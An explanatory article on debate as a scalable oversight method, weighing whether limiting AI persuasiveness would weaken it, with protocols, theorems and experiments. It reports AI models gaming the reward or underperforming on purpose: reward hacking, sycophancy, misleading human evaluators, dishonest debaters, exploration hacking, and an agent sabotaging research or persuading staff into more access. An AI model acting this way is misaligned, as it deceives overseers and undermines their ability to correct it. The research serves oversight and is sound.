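# Does AI debate as an oversight method give a reason not to suppress persuasive argument?

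## What is debate-based oversight, and why might limits on persuasion weaken it?

Debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the field that seeks ways for a weaker supervisor to judge the work of a more capable AI system. Two AI models argue over a question, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides which is right, and developers use the verdict to train the models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

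Debate needs models that argue well, but *Artificial Influence*, a 2023 analysis of AI-driven persuasion, warns that highly persuasive AI systems could contribute to a loss of human control over the future once they are everywhere. One natural response is to make AI models less persuasive, but if judges depend on skilled arguers to find the truth, this could weaken debate as a way to keep AI systems honest.

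### Why human feedback stops working

Most developers refine their language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those scores, and reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model to do the scoring instead. It is cheaper, and developers can apply it to tasks that have no answer key.

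Both methods assume that whoever does the scoring can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how far that assumption holds. A person can label an image, so a model can learn by imitation. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in an unfamiliar robot's body, but people can recognise a good one, and their ratings are enough to train on. On harder tasks even ratings fail, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the difficulty formally. If people want a model to compute a function that they cannot compute themselves, it is unclear how they should train the model to do it or how they could check that it had learned.

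Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. This is a form of reward hacking, which means learning to score well on the training signal without doing the intended task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bragging and misleading the user as typical results, since judges tend to reward these by mistake. The problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the model, which is the case scalable oversight has to deal with.

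An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows that a model's answers can be persuasive but wrong, or correct but unconvincing. A model trained with an ordinary, imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. Training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, increased correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this reward did not encourage better explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked the answer as "unsure". A correct answer is of little use to an overseer if nobody can be convinced of it, which is partly why debate researchers want their models to be persuasive.

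### One debate, from question to reward

Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum debate game between two models. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a set limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice, the first model, answers "Alaska". A judge who saw only this answer wouldn't know whether there was a better destination. Bob, the second model, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge, who hadn't thought of passports, switches back to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.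 Suppose the judge decides for Bob.

The judge has not heard everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. The models followed a single line of argument, each challenging what seemed the weakest point in the other's case. The idea is that one such line between strong opponents is good evidence about all the arguments they left out.

The judge's verdict is then converted into a numerical reward for each debater. Kenton and colleagues ask a judge model for its decision eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes, so if Bob wins six of the eight, he receives 0.75 and Alice receives 0.25. With a human judge, the rewards can be based on the judge's stated confidence. In the version Bowman (2023) described to an alignment workshop in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in one answer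 gives its defender a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to make winning arguments more likely in future. The two debaters are often copies of one model, which therefore learns from both sides of the debate. Because human time is expensive, developers can also train another model to predict the judge's decisions and use it for most of the debates.

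This setup is meant to discourage bad answers. If Alice gives a false answer, Bob earns reward by exposing it, and Alice should learn to stop. The scheme works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support that claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

After training, users can take the model's opening answer to a question without holding a debate. That answer comes from the same model that learned to win arguments in front of a judge.

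### Who chooses the side a debater defends

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often run assigned-side debates instead, telling each model which answer to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They took reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one, and gave one answer to each debater. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Researchers use this information asymmetry to stand in for the gap in ability between a future AI system and its supervisor.

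An audience member at Bowman's talk asked why debaters should be assigned sides at all, since scientists usually get at the truth through something closer to peer review, where people argue for what they believe. Bowman answered that we can trust this arrangement among people because someone who wants to argue for a claim usually believes it. He was unwilling to assume the same about language models, which he compared to the parties in a criminal trial, where everybody's motives are somewhat suspect. He still thought there was room to move towards peer review, especially for open-ended questions.

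When debaters are assigned sides on a question with one right answer and one wrong one, one debater always defends the wrong answer. That debater can quote accurately and reason carefully from sentence to sentence, but its job is still to bring the judge to a false conclusion. Only the other one fits the description people sometimes give of the ideal debater, a model that makes the strongest honest case for its position.

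This also affects what researchers measure. Persuasiveness, as the debate literature uses the word, is how often a judge comes to accept the position that a model defends, whether or not the position is true. Khan and colleagues count debater $D_1$ as more persuasive than debater $D_2$ in front of judge $J$ if

$$\bar{\omega}_1(D_1, D_2, J) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\bar{\omega}_1$ is the share of questions on which the judge picks $D_1$'s answer, averaged over a first run and a second run with the sides swapped. The swap is there for fairness, as some answers are easier to defend than others. It also means that half of the debates behind every persuasiveness score are ones in which the model was arguing for something false. A separate quantity, the truth advantage, is the margin by which a speaker does better when defending a true position than when defending a false one. A model could become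 more persuasive while its truth advantage grew, shrank or stayed the same.

Other researchers avoid forcing a model to lie by using proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives an answer and the other assesses or attacks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer, which makes it more like a checker than an advocate. Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for their critic. One told it to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only real flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. In both cases, their scoring rewarded the critic for votes the proposer lost, so even without being assigned a wrong answer to defend, the critic could still gain by making a correct solution look wrong.

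Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent, often while a judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline and made their consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person has to rely on one expert who may be dishonest. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not give makes consultancy look artificially weak, so they use an "open" consultancy in which the model defends its own answer.

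*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one deployed model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Ordinary chatbot use therefore looks much more like consultancy than debate, so we may learn little from good debate results about how safe it is for a persuasive model to talk to someone alone.

### Persuasion and manipulation

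Persuasion includes both a doctor explaining test results and a salesman inventing a deadline. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. Other kinds, such as playing on someone's emotions to make them act, need not involve a false belief.

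The definitions concern the means a speaker uses, not whether the conclusion is true. A debater with the right answer can still manipulate the judge, for instance by writing at great length because the judge tends to favour longer arguments. Rational argument can also lead to harm, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Even if the debaters avoid tricks, an overseer still needs the judge to reach the right answer.

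El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites real evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. The same difficulty arises in debate transcripts when a debater defends a wrong answer with genuine but carefully chosen quotations. The debater is offering evidence and misrepresenting the story at the same time, and it is not obvious where a rule should draw the line.

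Irving and colleagues saw the danger early, titling one section of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behaved honestly, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply, so the two models could collude on lies that sounded consistent. Irving and colleagues preferred to rely on each debater to expose the other's dishonesty. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a listener asked whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation. The speaker gave much the same reply, that the other debater has to point the manipulation out, and added that the judge can refuse to accept arguments from a debater who breaks agreed rules of engagement.

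### Ways to limit persuasion

Here, a limit on persuasion means any measure that reduces a model's ability, willingness or opportunity to persuade. These measures can differ greatly in practice.

The most drastic option is to remove the capability during training, so that the model cannot argue persuasively even when asked to. A developer might leave certain material out of the training data, or try to alter the parts of the network that produce persuasive text. El-Sayed and colleagues hope that research into how models work internally will eventually help developers find and address the mechanisms behind manipulation, though they stress how hard it is to understand networks with billions of parameters.

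Developers can also leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse to use it. They can use reinforcement learning to penalise outputs that human raters or a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, judge to be manipulative. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for techniques such as fearmongering and scapegoating. Human raters may miss manipulation, or even reward it, because it often works without people noticing. A model trained to refuse only specific techniques such as fearmongering can still argue a case, but it cannot debate if it is trained to refuse to take sides on anything.

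A third group of measures restricts the products built on a model without changing the model itself. A company can instruct its chatbot to keep to a neutral style, filter manipulative passages out of its replies, or monitor conversations for problems. Governments can also restrict these products. The draft European rules that El-Sayed and colleagues quote included a ban on AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. *Artificial Influence* considers prohibition, requirements that AI agents identify themselves, efforts to build truthful AI, and legal remedies, and concludes that all of them would leave gaps.

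The people who run a debate can restrict what a debater may say, and debate researchers routinely do. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per argument, checked its quotations automatically against the story, and told the judge to trust only the verified quotations. Michael and colleagues allowed their human debaters 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation. Kenton and colleagues reduced their critic's reward in proportion to how far it exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They reported that a critic with so little space sometimes could not explain an objection with enough clarity or nuance, even where a fuller explanation might have helped the judge. Irving and colleagues had a further reason for short statements, since they doubted that a hostile model could take control of a judge's mind with a single sentence.

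### The argument from debate

The case against suppressing persuasion rests on four premises.

1. Overseeing highly capable AI systems will require debate or something like it.
2. Debate works better when the debaters are more persuasive.
3. Limits on persuasion would make models worse debaters.
4. Developers could not confine that loss to the harmful uses of persuasion.

Developers should therefore preserve models' ability to persuade rather than suppress it, train models to persuade by giving relevant reasons, and penalise manipulation.

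The failure of human feedback creates a need for debate if no better remedy turns up. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this need by outlining how a developer might one day argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company will not sabotage the work. The whole argument depends on the reward signal from debate training. The paper also names alternatives, such as amplification, in which a system answers a hard question by combining the answers to easier ones. Some alternatives keep the exchange of arguments but drop the competition between models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their differences step by step towards an agreed answer, which a judge then checks. The models still have to explain themselves to the judge, but they have much less reason to try to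 beat each other.

The main evidence that persuasive debaters help judges comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that judges gave more correct answers as the debaters became more persuasive. The argument that limits on persuasion would weaken debate assumes that finding the decisive objection and explaining it so that a judge understands it are parts of a single skill, so suppressing the ability to convince would also suppress some of that skill. This loss is hard to confine because debate training produces a single model. If that model also answers the public, any change a developer makes to its persuasive ability will affect both its debating and its public answers.

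The conclusion depends on all four premises. If developers could oversee AI adequately without having models argue, they could give up persuasive models without weakening oversight. If judges did just as well with less persuasive debaters, limiting persuasion would not weaken debate. Nor would a limit that removed flattery and tricks but left models able to find and explain objections. And if a company could keep a persuasive model in the laboratory for debates while releasing a more restrained one to the public, it could suppress persuasion where it does harm and still have the debaters it needs.

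## Why should an honest debater be able to beat a dishonest one?

Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and debate can reward honesty only if they are right. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it must decide which animal it shows. The players can say anything they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to more claims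 about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew what they were doing.

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. If lying is harder than refuting lies, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. That would be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this requirement.

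### How a dispute shrinks to one checkable step

A debate can test a very large claim by repeatedly narrowing the disagreement. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are 12 primes between 0 and 31, when there are really 11. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all.

Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 12, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice has to split that half the same way, and they repeat this until the range contains only one number.

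| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 26, 1 at 27 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 | no further split |

The judge tests 27, finds that it is 3 × 9, and rules for Bob. This took five additions and one test. Every round halves the range, so exposing a false count over about a billion numbers would take only thirty rounds. If Alice had said 11 and split it honestly, Bob could have disputed any range he liked and the judge would still have found her right.

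### What perfect debaters could prove to a limited judge

To see how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, $H$ can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model proposes a solution $x$ and $H$ merely checks it, they can settle harder ones, just as it is easier to check a completed sudoku than to solve it. If an opponent can then reply with an objection $y$, they can settle any question $q$ of the form

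$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

which says that Alice has a move $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever Bob answers.

Each extra turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, but no faster than a fixed power of that size, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical system over an astronomically large number of steps. A judge who could never do such a computation could still rule correctly on its result.

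The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge applies $H$ without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that an AI system, however advanced, is still a computer and is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. If it knows better than people do, that is probably because it has learned facts about the world that they haven't. In that case the theorem doesn't address the gap that matters, which is in knowledge rather than computing power.

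### The digit experiment

Language models could not hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a handful of pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and each announced a digit, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge decided which digit fitted them better.

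Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies about each image. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These results depended on the liar announcing its digit in advance. When the liar could change its story during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The liar succeeded most often when it claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. If they are right, this rule hurt the honest debater more even though it applied to both sides, because the honest debater could otherwise have ruled out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

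The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while searching. They also couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like, whereas a debater using language can misstate the evidence as well as select it.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob won the prime-counting game because he always knew which half to dispute. This is easy with 32 numbers, but with a very large range he would need the unlimited computing power that the theorem gives him. Human debaters don't have that power. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many on physics questions, and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

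Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can establish that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. He picks a number $X$ and says that there are no factors below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but she would have to factor the number to say reliably which one. If she guesses, he splits the range again. The method that exposed Alice's false count fails here because the honest debater's guesses will almost never lead to an actual factor. She can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof.

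Barnes and Christiano think a judge could cope with this case, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking her proof, so a failure to find the liar's mistake means little. But they could not see how to separate honest from dishonest arguments in the physics debates. The liar in those debates chose a sub-claim that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true even if his answer was wrong. He argued for it, built on it, and repeated the process until he was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support his answer. The honest arguments were long too. One had more than twenty steps with only one branch worked out to the end, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win it.

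Barnes and Christiano had already found remedies for several other tricks. To stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, for example, they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If the copy explains a statement differently, the judge can see the inconsistency. None of this solved obfuscation, and they concluded that debate can establish trust in an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single error, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many errors. They believed that many important decisions aren't supported by any such argument.

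Being more eloquent wouldn't help the honest debater here. She cannot tell the judge where the mistake is because she doesn't know.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to deal with obfuscation is to stop splitting claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because Bob can go through every step, Alice can no longer hide an error in a claim that nobody can check. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The protocols are meant for tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no company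 could pay experts to read every draft produced in training.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because it has a clear methodological flaw, and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob challenges her, raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. Otherwise, Bob wins.

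Tiny errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument. The protocol therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If no single human judgement changes in probability by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must satisfy

$$|\text{change in probability of the final answer}| < K\delta$$

for some number $K$. The number of human judgements that the protocol requires grows with $K^2$. If $K$ is small, the judge saves a great deal of work. For an argument with $T$ steps $K$ can be as large as $T$ itself, and the savings disappear once it reaches about $\sqrt{T}$.

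The proof also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and that there is an argument a person could in principle check from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate would still work if human judgement were wrong on some questions. Requiring a complete written argument is also a serious restriction. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be 90% confident in an answer for good reasons, such as long experience, that they could never turn into steps for a layperson to verify.

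### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims but change Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. In the last round, human judgement settles one small question. Alice earns reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she names its direction correctly.

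Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, it will be off by about 0.01, and she will gain almost nothing. In this game Alice loses if she can't find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the older game Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw in her argument.

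This makes life harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can undermine a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. If her conclusion depends on all ten subclaims, a one-in-ten doubt about each is compatible with the conclusion being certainly false. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

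$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

For the ten-part argument, $\rho$ is 10. Arguments that pool many pieces of evidence can do better, with a lower $\rho$. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. In a debate whose subclaims are nested $d$ levels deep, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to

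$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover who often lies therefore earns less than an honest one. The second guarantee does not require stability, so the protocol remains safe when an argument is unstable, although it may reject a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is likely to happen with mathematical proofs, in which everything can depend on one step, and suggest having software check those instead.

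The guarantees have limits. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when there are ten, so each split can have only a few branches. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers also shrinks with each extra level. The result holds only on average, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. The theory is also recent and not entirely settled. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 revision corrects it with a new definition of stability.

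Some claims of this kind may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They design proofs in which a single model convinces a weaker verifier. In one of their methods, the verifier checks only a small sample of the human judgements behind a computation. This works when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of those judgements are wrong. No such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

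Robustness and stability are different conditions, but both exclude arguments that a small error can overturn. Debate may therefore be least necessary on some of the questions where prover-estimator debate looks most promising. That would weaken the first premise of the argument from debate, that overseeing capable systems will require debate or something like it. But so far, Chen and colleagues have results only for computations written as logical circuits, which are very different from a language model's reasoning in English.

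### From a winning strategy to a trained model

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but a developer has to find them by training. The proof for prover-estimator debate, for example, constructs a suitable estimator using a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies what debaters can learn if they don't know in advance how the judge decides. They debate one question after another and see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. In one small example, Alice chooses both an answer and an argument for it. The judge rules correctly whatever Bob says if she uses the good argument, but agrees with Bob if she uses the bad one. If Bob always agrees with Alice, then a quarter of the time she starts with a wrong answer and a bad argument, wins every round, and never has a reason to change. If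 Bob always objects, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right answer.

The usual training objective, minimising losses in the worst case, gives Bob no reason to object, because in the worst case Alice always has an unanswerable argument and he loses whatever he does. The paper proposes that he minimise his regret instead, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. But in another example, two opposed debaters who minimise regret can get half of their answers wrong, while two who cooperate make at most one mistake. These are tiny problems constructed to illustrate a point, and real debates may turn out quite differently. Still, they give developers a reason to test cooperative versions before assuming that competition is the best way to learn from a judge.

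The paper also finds that a judge's errors can greatly increase the number of mistakes debaters make. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the right answer after each guess, $k$ wrong labels add roughly $k$ mistakes in the long run. In learning by debate, on some problems where the debaters would make $d$ mistakes with a reliable judge, they make on the order of $d \times k$ if the judge errs $k$ times. This holds even when the debaters cooperate, and it doesn't account for systematic biases in the judge, which a debater could learn to exploit.

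Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues worried that two debaters might both learn to be honest, stop encountering lies, and forget how to expose them, so that whichever one started lying again would win. Experiments with trained debaters, discussed later, are a better guide than theory to how often such problems occur.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets out what else would have to go right. They work with the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a longer account from UK AISI gives these conditions:

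- The debate protocol must prevent debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. The plan relies on prover-estimator debate for this, and so on stable arguments.
- Human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that arise.
- Training must find the best strategies. A model might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, which the institute calls exploration hacking.
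- Training must continue after deployment so that the model does not become less honest when it meets new situations.
- The model must work in a setting where a few mistakes cannot cause serious harm.

The institute would have the research agent work in an isolated data centre, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It excludes questions that involve value judgements. Even for this limited use, the team does not think anyone can yet make a strong case. In particular, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back during training.

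The plan also includes a second copy of the model, which advises the researchers but cannot run code. It can influence the world only by persuading people, so the developer would need a separate argument that it won't, for example, talk staff into giving it more access. The debate-trained model's ability to persuade is therefore a risk the developer has to control.

### Does the honest side need to be persuasive?

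An honest debater has to find the point that decides a dispute and present it so that the judge can check it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, none of which the judge understands. The debaters have to keep going until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can follow without knowing what the technical terms mean. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could judge such debates well.

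Getting to that point takes skill in explanation as well as analysis. An expert's actual reasons may be very different from any argument a layperson could follow, so an honest debater may have to construct a new argument for the judge. A model that could find errors but not explain them would lose debates it should win.

Other parts of ordinary persuasiveness play no role in the proofs. The judge in the theorems is a procedure for checking a step, so flattery and a confident manner don't affect it. If two perfect debaters argued before such a judge, the one with the true answer would always win. In assigned-side debates each would defend the truth half of the time, so each would score exactly one half on Khan and colleagues' persuasiveness measure, but their truth advantage would be as large as possible. Prover-estimator debate requires even less of one side, since Bob only has to supply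 well-judged probabilities.

With human judges, the honest debater may need to do more than refute the opponent. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will come to convince judges by revealing subtle arguments rather than by "misleading salesmanship". Under their rules, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. But if the opponent makes one moving argument and one weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one after the honest debater refutes the weak one. The honest debater then has to show the judge why that refutation is enough, which is persuasion in the everyday sense.

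The honest debater needs only enough persuasive skill to explain a decisive point to a judge who knows less, and sometimes to keep the judge's attention on it. None of the proofs requires a debater that can win over a judge when the debater is wrong, and every protocol described here is designed to make that ability useless.

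## Do more persuasive debaters lead judges to more correct answers?

The proofs assume a judge who always checks a step correctly. Real judges make mistakes, so only experiments can show whether persuasive debaters help them. Khan and colleagues reported that they do, but in the first two of three earlier studies led by researchers at New York University, debate did not help judges.

### Early debates between people

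All four studies used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with up to three snippets from the passage, and the writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to look through the passage and decide. They saw either the passage alone, the passage and the snippets, or the passage, the snippets and the arguments. The snippets made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

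The two arguments were written separately and did not respond to each other, so Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needed rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the passage and snippets chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% for those who also read the opening arguments and 72.2% for those who read the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant and did not point to a benefit.

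In both studies, judges could consult the passage and saw the best snippets even without a debate. The experiments therefore measured what arguments add for someone who already has the evidence. Michael and colleagues withheld the passage, so the judge knew only what the debaters chose to reveal about the story. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, which slightly lowered the judge's score.

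Judges reached the right answer in 84% of these debates and 74% of the consultancies. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

Michael and colleagues saw a trend when skilled humans replaced GPT-4. Judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. This was an early sign that persuasive skill might help a judge who hears both sides and harm one who hears only one. But the comparison covers only two levels of skill, and the GPT-4 results were not significantly different from the human ones. GPT-4 was also worse than the humans in ways other than persuasion. In debates it quoted about a third as much new text per round, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. As a consultant, it lied so badly that judges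 were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

### Selecting arguments that convince the judge

Khan and colleagues wanted to compare debaters across a much wider range of persuasiveness. They kept the hidden story and the assigned sides, added the automatic check on quotations, and ran each debate for three rounds. The debaters made simultaneous opening statements in the first round, attacked each other's case in the second, and answered the criticism in the third. Consultants could write 300 words at a time, twice the limit for a debater, so that the judge could read as much expert text in a consultancy as in a debate.

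Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive with best-of-$N$ sampling. The debater writes $N$ versions of its next argument. Another model, which cannot see the story, reads each version next to a placeholder reply in which the opponent insists on being right. This model estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer, and the version with the highest estimate goes into the debate. The model isn't given the correct answer, so the method selects whichever version it finds most convincing. Khan and colleagues also tried having a model criticise a draft before the debater rewrote it, but this improved persuasiveness less.

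The researchers built 20 debaters from four 2023 models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some used no selection, while the most heavily optimised chose from 32 versions of each argument. The debaters competed in a Swiss tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records. This took 40 pairings, compared with 190 if every debater had met every other. Each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Every debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, to measure how accurate the judge was with debaters of that strength.

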